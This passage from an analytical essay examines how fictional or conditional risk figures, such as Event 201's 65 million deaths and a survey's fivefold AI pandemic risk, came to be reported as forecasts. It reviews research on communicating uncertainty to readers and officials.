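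The lessons can still be right. Intelligence Rising deliberately exaggerated the pace of AI progress, but that pace turned out to be closer to reality than its designers' own forecasts. Designers also don't control everything. In Munich, most participants turned down one of the six measures on offer. Designers have the most influence over whether a disaster happens and how large it is. In Righetti's model nearly every attempt fails, even with AI, but an exercise about a failed attempt would give ministers little to do.

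Designers could test how much a conclusion depends on their numbers by running the same exercise with different ones. Some groups might be given the Munich scenario's 60 million deaths, and others the 430,000 that polio's rate of paralysis would imply. If both sets of groups preferred managed access, that preference would not depend on the death toll. If only the groups given the higher toll wanted urgent action, the urgency would have come from the stipulated 10%.

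## How illustrative numbers come to be read as estimates

People who attend a tabletop exercise know its death toll is fictional because the organisers tell them, but people who see the figure in a news story may not know this. In January 2020, journalists reported the 65 million deaths in Event 201, a pandemic exercise held three months earlier, as a prediction about a real virus. In July 2025, a conditional forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey was repeated without some of its qualifications on the day it came out.

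### From a fictional virus to a real one

Three days before the Event 201 exercise, its organisers called the outbreak "fictional" in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019). In the scenario, an invented coronavirus called CAPS spread from pigs to farm workers in South America. According to *The Event 201 scenario*, the story "ends at the 18-month point, with 65 million deaths". Journalists kept the fictional label at first. Gizmodo, covering the exercise that October, wrote of a "fictional plague" and a "pretend virus".

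The wording began to change after doctors in Wuhan found a real coronavirus. On 23 January 2020, the headline of Business Insider India's *Health experts issued an ominous warning about a coronavirus pandemic* (2020) continued, "Their simulation showed it could kill 65 million people." The story made clear that CAPS was imaginary, but it alternated between CAPS and the Wuhan virus and quoted the exercise's director, Eric Toner, on both. Business Insider's summary of the story, which survives in a blog post called *Pandemic Simulation Predicts 65 Million Could Die* (2020), used a stronger verb, stating that Toner's scenario had "predicted that 65 million people could die within 18 months".

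Headlines soon stopped mentioning the simulation, as in the Nigerian site Tribune Online's *Leading US health experts predicted coronavirus could kill 65 million people in a year*. The one-year period probably came from a misreading. Business Insider India had written that the virus spread around the globe in six months and that "a year later, it had killed 65 million people", which adds up to 18 months, and Tribune Online's article contains almost the same sentence. The article also says that people "would be wiped out", whereas its headline says only that the virus could kill them.

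Gulf News' *Attacking the respiratory tract* said experts had reportedly predicted that "new coronavirus could kill 65 million people in a year". The added word "new" tied the forecast to the real outbreak. The Source's *Health Experts Predict 100 Million to Succumb to Coronavirus By 2021* changed the number as well, giving both 100 million and 65 million as Toner's prediction without explaining the difference.

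On 24 January the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that it had made no prediction, and that the inputs for its fictional virus were not similar to those of the real one. A week later, Snopes' *Did Health Experts ‘Predict’ New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?* (2020) reported that the Daily Mail had also used the word "predicted" and had later corrected its article. But Snopes described the stories as warning of 65 million deaths "annually", when the figure was the total for a single 18-month pandemic.

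Even some writers who warned against reading Event 201's toll of 65 million deaths as a forecast were wrong about where it came from. Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News from a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* (2020) calls it "an estimate from a panel of health, security, and economic experts". Full Fact's *Event 201 didn't predict the Covid-19 pandemic* says the participants "estimated the fictional pandemic would kill 65 million people". In fact, the organisers gave participants the toll, which came from Rivers's model of a fictional virus. Both accounts present a model's output as the judgement of a group, which sounds more like evidence.

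Full Fact was responding to readers who had heard that the organisers knew about the pandemic in advance. It replied that similar exercises had not come just before similar outbreaks, and that scientists already considered coronaviruses likely to cause a pandemic. The conspiracy theory rests on the same mistake as the headlines, which is to treat the exercise as a description of the real outbreak. A disclaimer does little to counter the theory, because believers would expect the conspirators to deny everything.

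### Why the disclaimer failed

When Johns Hopkins ran an exercise about a fictional coronavirus outbreak in October 2019, readers had no real outbreak to confuse it with. By January 2020 a real coronavirus was spreading, and a writer could blur the two by leaving out the word "fictional". That coincidence doesn't fully explain why illustrative numbers are read as estimates, because The Week's *Global pandemic could wipe out 900 million people* covered an earlier Johns Hopkins exercise, Clade X, when no such outbreak existed. In that simulation, 150 million people had died after 20 months.

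The organisers called the outbreak fictional, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also describes it as "scientifically plausible" on its *Event 201* page. Rivers described the model as a "realistic representation" of how a new disease could become a pandemic, and its numbers as "conservative", because they covered only severe infections in 300 cities worldwide and 300 in the United States. A conservative figure is normally one that the true value probably exceeds, but a fictional pandemic has no true value. Rivers also pointed out that the model erred in the other direction, because it left out the slowdown that tends to occur in real outbreaks as people change their behaviour.

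Toner told Nautilus in March 2020 that the model was "relatively crude" and that the organisers had only wanted it to "tee up some discussion". He was reasonably confident in its results for the first few months, but said the error ranges became very large later in the scenario. The 65 million deaths that journalists reported were the toll at the very end of the scenario, so the figure was one of the model's least reliable.

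The more specific denials came late. Johns Hopkins issued its statement a day after the Business Insider story. The model description now online opens with a warning that the model "cannot be applied" to the 2019-nCoV outbreaks, but the document is dated 11 October 2019, before anyone had identified that virus, so someone must have added the warning later. The Johns Hopkins statement also repeated the 65 million figure without offering a better one, which left worried readers with only that number to remember.

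### The fivefold increase in risk

The 2025 survey instead produced a sincere estimate that depended on a condition. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could equal the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Tests published in April 2025 showed that OpenAI's o3 model had met the condition.

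On 1 July 2025, TIME reported the survey under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict", which did not show that the forecast was conditional. The article began by comparing the risk with that of "just a year ago". Further down, it explained the condition correctly, warned that forecasts of very rare events are unreliable, and noted that most participants had not expected AI to pass the test until after 2030.

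TIME changed other details too. The survey asked about an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, which TIME called a pandemic. It also called the median expert "the average expert", which suggests a different measure. TIME reported that safeguards could bring the risk "back down to 0.4%", apparently from 1.5%, but the 0.4% belongs to a separate scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus and the risk without safeguards is 1.25%. This mistake was easy to make because the Forecasting Research Institute's own abstract gives the 1.5% and, a few sentences later, the 0.4%, without mentioning the change of scenario.

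TIME's *In the Loop* newsletter, published the same day, called the results "the first hard numbers" on the subject. It also loosened the condition, replacing a high score on a particular test with the ability to "provide human-level virology advice" and, in another sentence, with AI that could "reliably give advice on how to build a bioweapon". By 28 July, the print version of TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) had shortened "a study of top experts' predictions" to "a study of top experts". Without the word "predictions", a reader could easily think the experts had measured something.

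### Does meeting the condition justify the headline?

Readers can reasonably treat a conditional forecast as a current estimate once its condition is met. If a forecaster says the risk is 1.5% provided that AI passes a test, and AI passes, she should now say 1.5% unless she has learned something else relevant. The headline also included "could" and attributed the claim to experts. Later research by Zhang and colleagues supports part of the experts' reasoning. It concluded that language models can enable people with little training in biology to perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks, which weakens one natural barrier to dangerous work.

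The comparison with a year earlier is harder to defend, because the survey's forecasts were both for 2028, not for 2024 or 2025. The 0.3% was the median expert's forecast before knowing whether AI would pass, so it already allowed for some chance of a pass. If a forecaster with these two figures thought a pass 10% likely, her estimate of the risk without a pass must be about 0.17%, because 10% × 1.5% + 90% × 0.17% is about 0.3%. The risk with a pass would then be about nine times the risk without one, not five times. If she thought a pass only 1% likely, the ratio would be about 5.2.

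"Make" is also too strong, because the experts may have been responding partly to the fast general progress a pass would imply. They were also surprised by how early AI passed, and someone who sees AI pass a test five years before she expected might conclude either that AI is more dangerous than she thought or that the test was easier.

The "5 times" comes from dividing one median by another, which need not reflect what most experts believe. In this invented example, two of three experts think that the test result makes no difference:

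| | Risk before the test | Risk if AI passes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 times |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 0.3% | None |
| Expert C | 2% | 2% | None |
| *Median* | *0.3%* | *1.5%* | *5 times* |

Parry and colleagues provide the best available check on the headline. After AI had met the condition, they asked a different panel for a 2028 forecast. If the earlier experts' conditional forecast had carried over, the new median should have been about 1.5%. It was 0.3%, and at least three quarters of the 77 panellists gave 1% or less. The new question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the answers if anything.

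Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a much more demanding condition, a trial in which half the participants completed the core laboratory tasks. The median forecast then rose to 1.3%, close to 1.5%.

This check isn't decisive. The panels had different members, and some of the second group may not have known about the virology test result. They may also have expected safeguards to offset the danger, although American law still did not require DNA companies to screen orders. TIME reported that the institute planned to survey the original experts again, which would be a more direct test.

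Meeting the condition therefore justifies saying that the median expert's earlier answer implied a 1.5% risk for 2028, but not that AI has made pandemics five times more likely than they were a year ago.

### Missing ranges and reused results

"Experts predict" also leaves out how few experts took part. According to *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, the institute invited 1,500 experts and 46 (3%) completed the survey. The organisers had told invitees to expect 5 to 15 hours' work, so those who finished were probably more interested in the subject than those who declined.

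When people disagree widely, a larger sample doesn't make a single number more representative. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites the answers of 1,321 AI researchers on existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, while the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A journalist could truthfully report either 5% or 16% as the researchers' view, and readers would probably assume a consensus either way. Language models' answers to the same question varied much less, averaging 10.2%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Somebody who consulted several chatbots would therefore see little of the disagreement among researchers.

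One organisation's model is sometimes reported as the view of a whole profession. In 2023 the forecasting company Airfinity put the chance of another pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 within ten years at 27.5%, or about 3% a year. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reposted Fortune's article on the forecast, *Disease forecasters are convinced there’s a 27% chance of another COVID-like pandemic* (2023). The article itself used a much weaker verb than its headline, saying that Airfinity's modelling "suggests" the figure.

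Researchers, too, can drop qualifications when they reuse a calculated value as data. On its *Event 201* page, the Johns Hopkins centre writes that recent studies show pandemics "will be the cause of an average annual economic loss" of $570 billion. That figure is an average from economic models and, like the toy hazard's 1,000 deaths a year, does not describe a usual year. Anterola and colleagues similarly based their figure for AI's added cyber harm, $67.9 billion a year, on an earlier and very uncertain estimate of the total cost of cybercrime, and that uncertainty is lost when someone quotes only the $67.9 billion.

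Qualifications can disappear within a single official document. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyses a bill on advanced AI. Its opening summary puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The bill's definition, on the next page, also counts serious injuries and requires only that the AI model "materially contribute" to the harm. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 200 would meet the definition but not the summary's threshold. These are legal thresholds, not estimates of risk, but a modeller who took them from the summary would count too few events.

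In testimony to Congress that December, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) described the virology test results more carefully than the headlines had. Pannu reported that some language models now outperform expert virologists on the test, but did not claim that this multiplied the risk by any particular number.

### Dismissing too much

People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good evidence because it appears beside a doubtful number. In spring 2020 Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, cited projections that the state might need "up to 140,000 hospital beds" for COVID-19 patients. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) list this among forecasts that proved wrong, because only about 18,500 patients were in hospital by 10 April. But 140,000 was an upper limit, and Cuomo was describing infections that doubled nearly every three days. New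 York had since closed its schools and most of its businesses. The projections may still have been too high, but a low count after a shutdown can't show how many beds the state would have needed without one.

In a similar overreaction, *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* recommends giving the survey's results little weight, partly because the response rate was only 3%. The low rate is a good reason not to treat 0.3% as the opinion of experts in general, but it matters less for comparisons between the same people's answers. If the 46 respondents were unusually worried and put every risk three times too high, the forecasts of 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them should have been about 0.42% and 0.13%, and safeguards would still reduce the risk by about two thirds.

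Righetti explicitly makes his main result, a yearly risk of about 1%, conditional on a ten-point gain for science graduates in the laboratory. The 2025 trial suggests that the models of the time did not provide such a large gain. To work out what a smaller gain would mean, a modeller would still need the number of graduates, which comes largely from official statistics, and the death tolls of natural epidemics.

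Johns Hopkins was right that its inputs for Event 201 differed from those of the real virus, but anyone reassured by this would have underestimated how fast COVID-19 spread. In Rivers's model for the exercise, each patient infected 1.7 others on average, while Nautilus put the figure for COVID-19 at 2 to 2.5. Starting from one case, the tenth round of infection would produce about 200 new cases at 1.7, about 1,000 at 2 and about 9,500 at 2.5.

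## Presenting numbers so that readers know what they are

Modellers can't stop journalists from shortening their sentences, but they can choose which parts are easy to cut. They also have to decide how openly to discuss a number's weaknesses, and many fear that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. Psychologists have tested whether it does, mostly with official statistics rather than risk models.

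### Ranges and trust

In the first of four online experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure with a statement that there was some uncertainty and it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Trust in the number averaged 4.52 out of seven for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague statement.

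Across all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range made almost no difference to trust in the people who produced the number. In a further test with 1,531 readers on the BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate had no significant effect on trust.

The word "estimated" did no harm either, but people who read that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure was just as certain as people who read "116,000" did. A modeller who relies on one word, such as "illustrative", may also fail to convey uncertainty.

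Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Adding a range to a hospitalisation rate lowered trust in it by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague sentence lowered it by 0.26. In their second study, half of the 2,309 British adults read a forecast, which is closer to risk modelling. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 to the forecast of 591 deaths a day did not significantly reduce trust.

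A less encouraging explanation is that readers barely notice ranges. In that second study, people who saw a range thought the number no more uncertain than people who saw none. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, readers' sense of the uncertainty did not change significantly. The results may not carry over to Righetti's AI scenario, where the yearly risk is 0.15% to 13%. The upper end of that range is more than 80 times the lower end, compared with about 13 times for the widest range in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments. Some people also react badly to ranges. In earlier studies covered by the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

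Policymakers also pay too little attention to ranges. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed officials, aid staff and researchers, mostly at development-bank workshops. Participants estimated what a development programme would achieve, saw a study result with a confidence interval of randomly varied width, and then estimated again. They took too little account of the width, and their final 95% ranges were 31% narrower than the evidence justified.

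Participants responded better to a study's sample size than to the equivalent confidence interval, and better to an interval when they also saw the range that held the middle half of the distribution. A risk modeller can easily add that range. In the toy simulation with a 90% interval of about 40 to 26,000 expected deaths a year, half of the runs fall between about 260 and 3,800. Giving both ranges shows readers that results near 26,000 are possible but unusual.

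### Words that stand for probabilities

Many official bodies use words instead of numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how people interpret such terms in 24 countries and 17 languages, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Readers everywhere took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most of the more than 11,000 volunteers put "very likely" at around 70%.

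Writing the number beside the word helped in every country, and for the most extreme terms it doubled the share of readers who understood them as intended. A separate conversion table helps only slightly, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, so the number belongs in the sentence itself. An organisation can also choose better words. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) presents word lists built from evidence of how people interpret each term. Readers understood these better than the lists used by the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence.

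Words work especially badly for very small probabilities. In the studies pooled by *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average. A writer who called Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year "rare" could lead readers to assume a risk more than sixty times too high.

Official scales also disagree with one another. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three of them: "likely" means 66–90% at EFSA, 66–100% at the IPCC and 60–90% at NATO. British intelligence analysts use a fourth scale, the probability yardstick:

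| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The yardstick is too coarse for probabilities of catastrophic misuse. Righetti's baseline of 0.15% and his AI scenario's 1% both count as a "remote chance", so a nearly sevenfold increase in risk would not change the wording.

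In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge it "likely or probable" that skills learned in war zones will make attempts at catastrophic terrorism more successful in the near term. But they warn that such terms describe only the direction of a change, not its size. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 1.1% would fit their judgement as well as a rise from 1% to 10%. They decline to build a formula for loss of human control over AI, the danger they understand least, because it would give "false precision".

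Kempkey and colleagues also rate their confidence, meaning the quality of their evidence, separately from the likelihood of an event, as British intelligence analysts do. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give one a 50% chance of beating the other, but with low confidence, and should expect to change that figure after reading one match report. Kempkey and colleagues are moderately confident about war-zone skills because there are documented cases, and least confident about AI helping armed groups to coordinate, which has no precedent. Labelling Righetti's 0.15% as low-confidence would warn officials that new evidence could change it substantially.

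### Reasonable worst cases

Britain's National Risk Register rates both the likelihood and the impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of an event that officials still consider plausible after setting aside highly unlikely variations. This gives emergency planners something definite to prepare for, but readers can easily attach the wrong probability to it. Suppose a hazard has a 1% chance of striking each year, and one strike in ten kills 100,000 people while the others kill far fewer. The worst case then has a probability of 0.1% a year. A reader who combines the 100,000 deaths with the 1% overstates the probability of that many deaths tenfold.

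Righetti suggests that his AI scenario would move lone-wolf epidemics into a more concerning category in frameworks like the register. The lowest three of the five likelihood bands in the 2023 edition are below 0.2%, 0.2–1% and 1–5%. Read as yearly chances, his baseline of 0.15% is in the lowest band and his more exact AI figure of 1.05% is just inside the third. His reviewers' median of 0.6% is in the second, and his own 90% interval covers four of the five bands. Giving the estimate a single position on the grid would make it look far more certain than it is. His model also counts epidemics anywhere in the world, while the register covers harm to Britain.

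### How officials react to numbers

Opponents of numerical probabilities in intelligence reports argue that the numbers create an illusion of rigour and make leaders too willing to act. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials. The officials read about fictional operations, such as a hostage rescue, with the chances given either in words or as percentages.

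In one group of 199, support for the rescue was lower with percentages than with words (4.52 compared with 5.33 out of seven), and support for waiting for more information was higher (4.11 compared with 3.14). In the other group, of 208, percentages made no significant difference to support overall. Neither result supports the fear that numbers encourage recklessness. Part of the drop in the first group, though, might have occurred because the researchers replaced "likely" with 65%, when some officials who read "likely" may have had a higher figure in mind.

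Numbers caused more trouble when officials had to produce them. Asked to estimate probabilities themselves, they were more overconfident with percentages than with words.

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) measured that overconfidence in 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chance that statements were true, such as that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

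Some of the officials first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. Friedman scored everyone by the average squared difference between their probabilities and the truth, so lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.250. Officials who had read the warning averaged 0.274, and the others averaged 0.291. The warning therefore closed about two fifths of the gap between the others' average and 0.250, but the warned officials would still have done better on average by answering 50% every time.

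Friedman also found that officials too readily believe whatever possibility they are asked about. He asked some to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others to estimate the chance of the reverse. The average answers to such pairs of questions should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. He recommends considering several possibilities at once. A briefing on Righetti's AI scenario could therefore give both the 99% chance of no lone-wolf epidemic in a given year and the 1% chance of one.

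His other advice, to treat a 10% chance as closer to 40%, is unsuitable for rare catastrophes, though it may help with questions about defence spending. An official who treated a yearly risk of 0.15% as 40% would overstate the danger more than 200 times.

### Several estimates side by side

A chart can show each person's estimate as a dot instead of merging them into one number. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, in *COP21 climate negotiators’ responses to climate model forecasts*, tested a similar chart on 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference. Participants first gave their own probabilities for how much the world would warm by 2100. They then saw climate models' forecasts for a particular path of emissions and gave probabilities for that path. One group saw a box showing the average forecast and the middle 90% of forecasts. A second group also saw dots for the models outside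 the box, and a third saw a dot for every model.

Most policymakers moved towards the forecasts, but they gave more weight to their earlier views. Those who saw every dot moved closest to them for three of the four temperature ranges. The format made no difference among 140 business students, so a modeller who tests a chart on students may learn little about how officials will read it. Officials may also need help with basic probability arithmetic. The four temperature ranges covered every possibility, but only 18% of respondents gave initial probabilities that added up to 100%.

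Moving closer to the forecasts is a good result only if the forecasts are good, and in a misuse model the dots would show people's judgements instead of climate simulations. They would still reveal disagreement that a single figure hides. With the three experts in the earlier example, who answered 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%, readers could see that one dot was far from the others. The main chart in Righetti's summary shows his own range beside a range based on his reviewers' median answers. Eleven separate dots would take up more space, and some readers would pick the one they liked best, but the chart would no longer make the reviewers look as if they agreed.

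### Ratios and sensitivity charts

Modellers sometimes report how much AI multiplies a risk, because errors that affect the estimates with and without AI equally cancel out, as the assumed death toll did in Walsh's ratio. A ratio is less reliable when an error affects one estimate more than the other. In Righetti's model, using the lower rate of attempts from his appendix cuts the hand-calculated multiplier from 8 to 2.4. A ratio also leaves out the starting point, so "seven times more likely" could describe a rise from 0.15% to 1% or from 10% to 70%. Rankings leave out even more, so a government that knows only which danger is largest can't tell how much to spend on it.

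A sensitivity chart shows which assumptions matter most. The modeller changes one parameter from the low end of its range to the high end, keeps the rest fixed and draws a bar from the lowest result to the highest. With the longest bar at the top, the shape gives the chart its usual name, a tornado diagram. These are two of the bars for Righetti's model, calculated by hand:

| Parameter changed | Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | With AI |
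|---|---|---|
| Escalation, from 10% to 40% | 0.09% to 0.35% | 0.7% to 2.8% |
| Operational success of the two less expert groups, from 10% to 70% | 0.14% to 0.23% | 0.6% to 2.6% |

At baseline, the bar for escalation is nearly three times as long as the bar for operational success. With AI, the two are about the same length, because the less expert groups then account for most of the risk. A reader who saw only the baseline chart would wrongly conclude that operational success hardly matters. The chart also doesn't show combined effects, because each bar shows the effect of changing a single parameter.

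Colour can show where numbers come from. In his summary table, Righetti uses blue for calculated values and orange for the main parameters that AI changes. But the colours disappear when someone copies the table as plain text. A column labelling each number "measured", "elicited", "calculated" or "assumed" would remain, though it would make the table wider.

### Labels and invented names

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security now opens its Event 201 page by stating that the scenario and the modelling inputs were fictional. Its *Tabletop Exercises* page has a similar notice above the full list of exercises, which includes Dark Winter and Clade X. A 2019 press release from the center warned in capital letters that the exercise and the disease were fictional, but the warning came near the end, after a line about funding.

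The new position is better for anyone who visits the page, but it doesn't help people who see "65 million deaths" in a headline. Invented names can help a little more because they appear in the story itself. Anyone who looks up Ankovia, the country in the 2025 Munich exercise, will find that it doesn't exist. "CAPS", the disease in Event 201, sounds like a real medical abbreviation, so it gives less warning.

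Values can also be made to look invented. The Munich scenario ends with 60,206,021 deaths, which looks like a count but depends on a stipulated rate of paralysis. "60 million" would have served the discussion just as well. Participants may take an exercise less seriously if its numbers are obviously invented, and designers want officials to argue as if the crisis were real. Modellers presenting a calculator or a report have less need for realism and can safely use round numbers.

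### A sentence that is hard to cut

Someone who wants to report Righetti's main result might write:

> AI raises the risk to 1% a year.

This leaves out whose estimate it is, what AI would have to do and how uncertain the figure is. It doesn't even name the risk. The obvious repair is to add the missing information at the end:

> Luca Righetti estimates that if AI taught enough science graduates to make a virus, the yearly risk of a lone-wolf epidemic could rise to 1% (90% interval 0.15% to 13%).

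Everything is there, but an editor can stop after "1%" and still have a complete sentence. Putting the condition first, as Righetti does in his abstract, doesn't solve the problem, because an editor can start after it. A safer version makes the condition the subject of the sentence and the interval the main result:

> Luca Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.02–1.4%. If AI taught another ten in every hundred science graduates how to make a virus and plan an attack, that range would rise to 0.15–13%, with a central estimate of 1%.

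The opening words of this sentence are its subject, so an editor who deletes Righetti's name has to replace it with another word to keep the sentence grammatical. The easiest part to cut is the ending, "with 1% in the middle", which contains the figure most likely to mislead on its own.

The central figure of 1% is worth keeping if there is room. In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, a range significantly lowered trust in the number only when it was given without a central figure. Headline writers who are given only a range are also tempted to use its upper end, as in "up to 13%".

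The new sentence is more than five times as long as the original and much harder to read. It still leaves out that the figures assume no new safeguards. A journalist could still write a new sentence from scratch, but would have to misreport the estimate to do so, whereas shortening the second version only requires leaving something out.

### Starting from the decision

Officials can avoid some of these problems by asking how likely a disaster would have to be for a safeguard to be worth its cost, as in the earlier example of one that cost $2 billion a year. If a measure costs $1 billion a year and halves the yearly chance p of a $1 trillion loss, it breaks even at:

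p = $1 billion ÷ (0.5 × $1 trillion) = 0.2%

Officials then need to decide only whether the risk is above or below 0.2% a year, and an expert who would hesitate to name a probability may be willing to answer that. The break-even point still depends on assumptions:

| Assumptions | Break-even yearly chance |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.2% |
| The measure cuts the risk by a fifth, not half | 0.5% |
| The government counts only 5% of a worldwide loss | 4% |
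| The loss is $22 trillion | 0.009% |

The second row could describe attackers who switch routes, since the defence in the earlier two-route example cut their overall chance of success only from 10% to 8%. The last row is based on Righetti's figures of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic and $8.75 million per life. Whether the measure is worthwhile can therefore depend more on how officials value the loss than on how likely they think it is.

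When an estimate is close to the break-even point, it also matters whether the estimate is a median or a mean. The expected saving depends on the mean probability, but Righetti's baseline of 0.15% is a median. It is below the break-even point of 0.2%, so the measure would seem too expensive. If his results followed a lognormal distribution with his interval of 0.02% to 1.4%, their mean would be about 0.35%, and the measure would be worth buying.

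After the forecasters who predicted the results of the 2025 laboratory trial learned the actual results, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak of roughly this cost fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, exactly the break-even point. A government that relied on that estimate would have no clear reason to buy the measure or to reject it, and would do better to look for a cheaper one.

### What to publish

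A modeller who follows all this advice publishes every parameter, its source and a chart of which parameters matter most. In a model of misuse, attackers can use that chart too, because ranking safeguards by how much each reduces the risk shows which ones are most worth avoiding.

In the example with two routes, a published model that revealed a secret defence would raise attackers' chance of success from 1% to 8%. A real model might reveal much less, since attackers may already know which steps are hard.

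Secrecy also keeps outsiders from correcting errors. Readers can find the mislabelled row in Righetti's summary table, and the apparent error in his rate of assassination plots, only because he published the parameters and his reasoning. They can't check his 20% chance of escalation in the same way because he withheld the details behind it, and at baseline that parameter has the longer of the two bars.

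As a compromise, his report suggests publishing a parameter's value but keeping sensitive reasons for it private. An attacker would gain little from knowing that a fifth of releases would escalate, but might benefit from knowing why the rest would fail. Reviewers can then partly check the value by publishing their own, as Righetti's eleven reviewers did for every parameter. The check is stronger if some of them have seen the private evidence and say so.

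This compromise becomes harder as models grow more detailed. If a model gives a single success rate for all the laboratory work, attackers learn only that the work is difficult. The stage-by-stage estimates that Anterola and colleagues want for biological attacks would show which stage is hardest, even without the reasons. A government could keep those estimates secret and announce only whether an AI model had crossed the threshold, but then nobody outside the government could discover that a label was the wrong way round.
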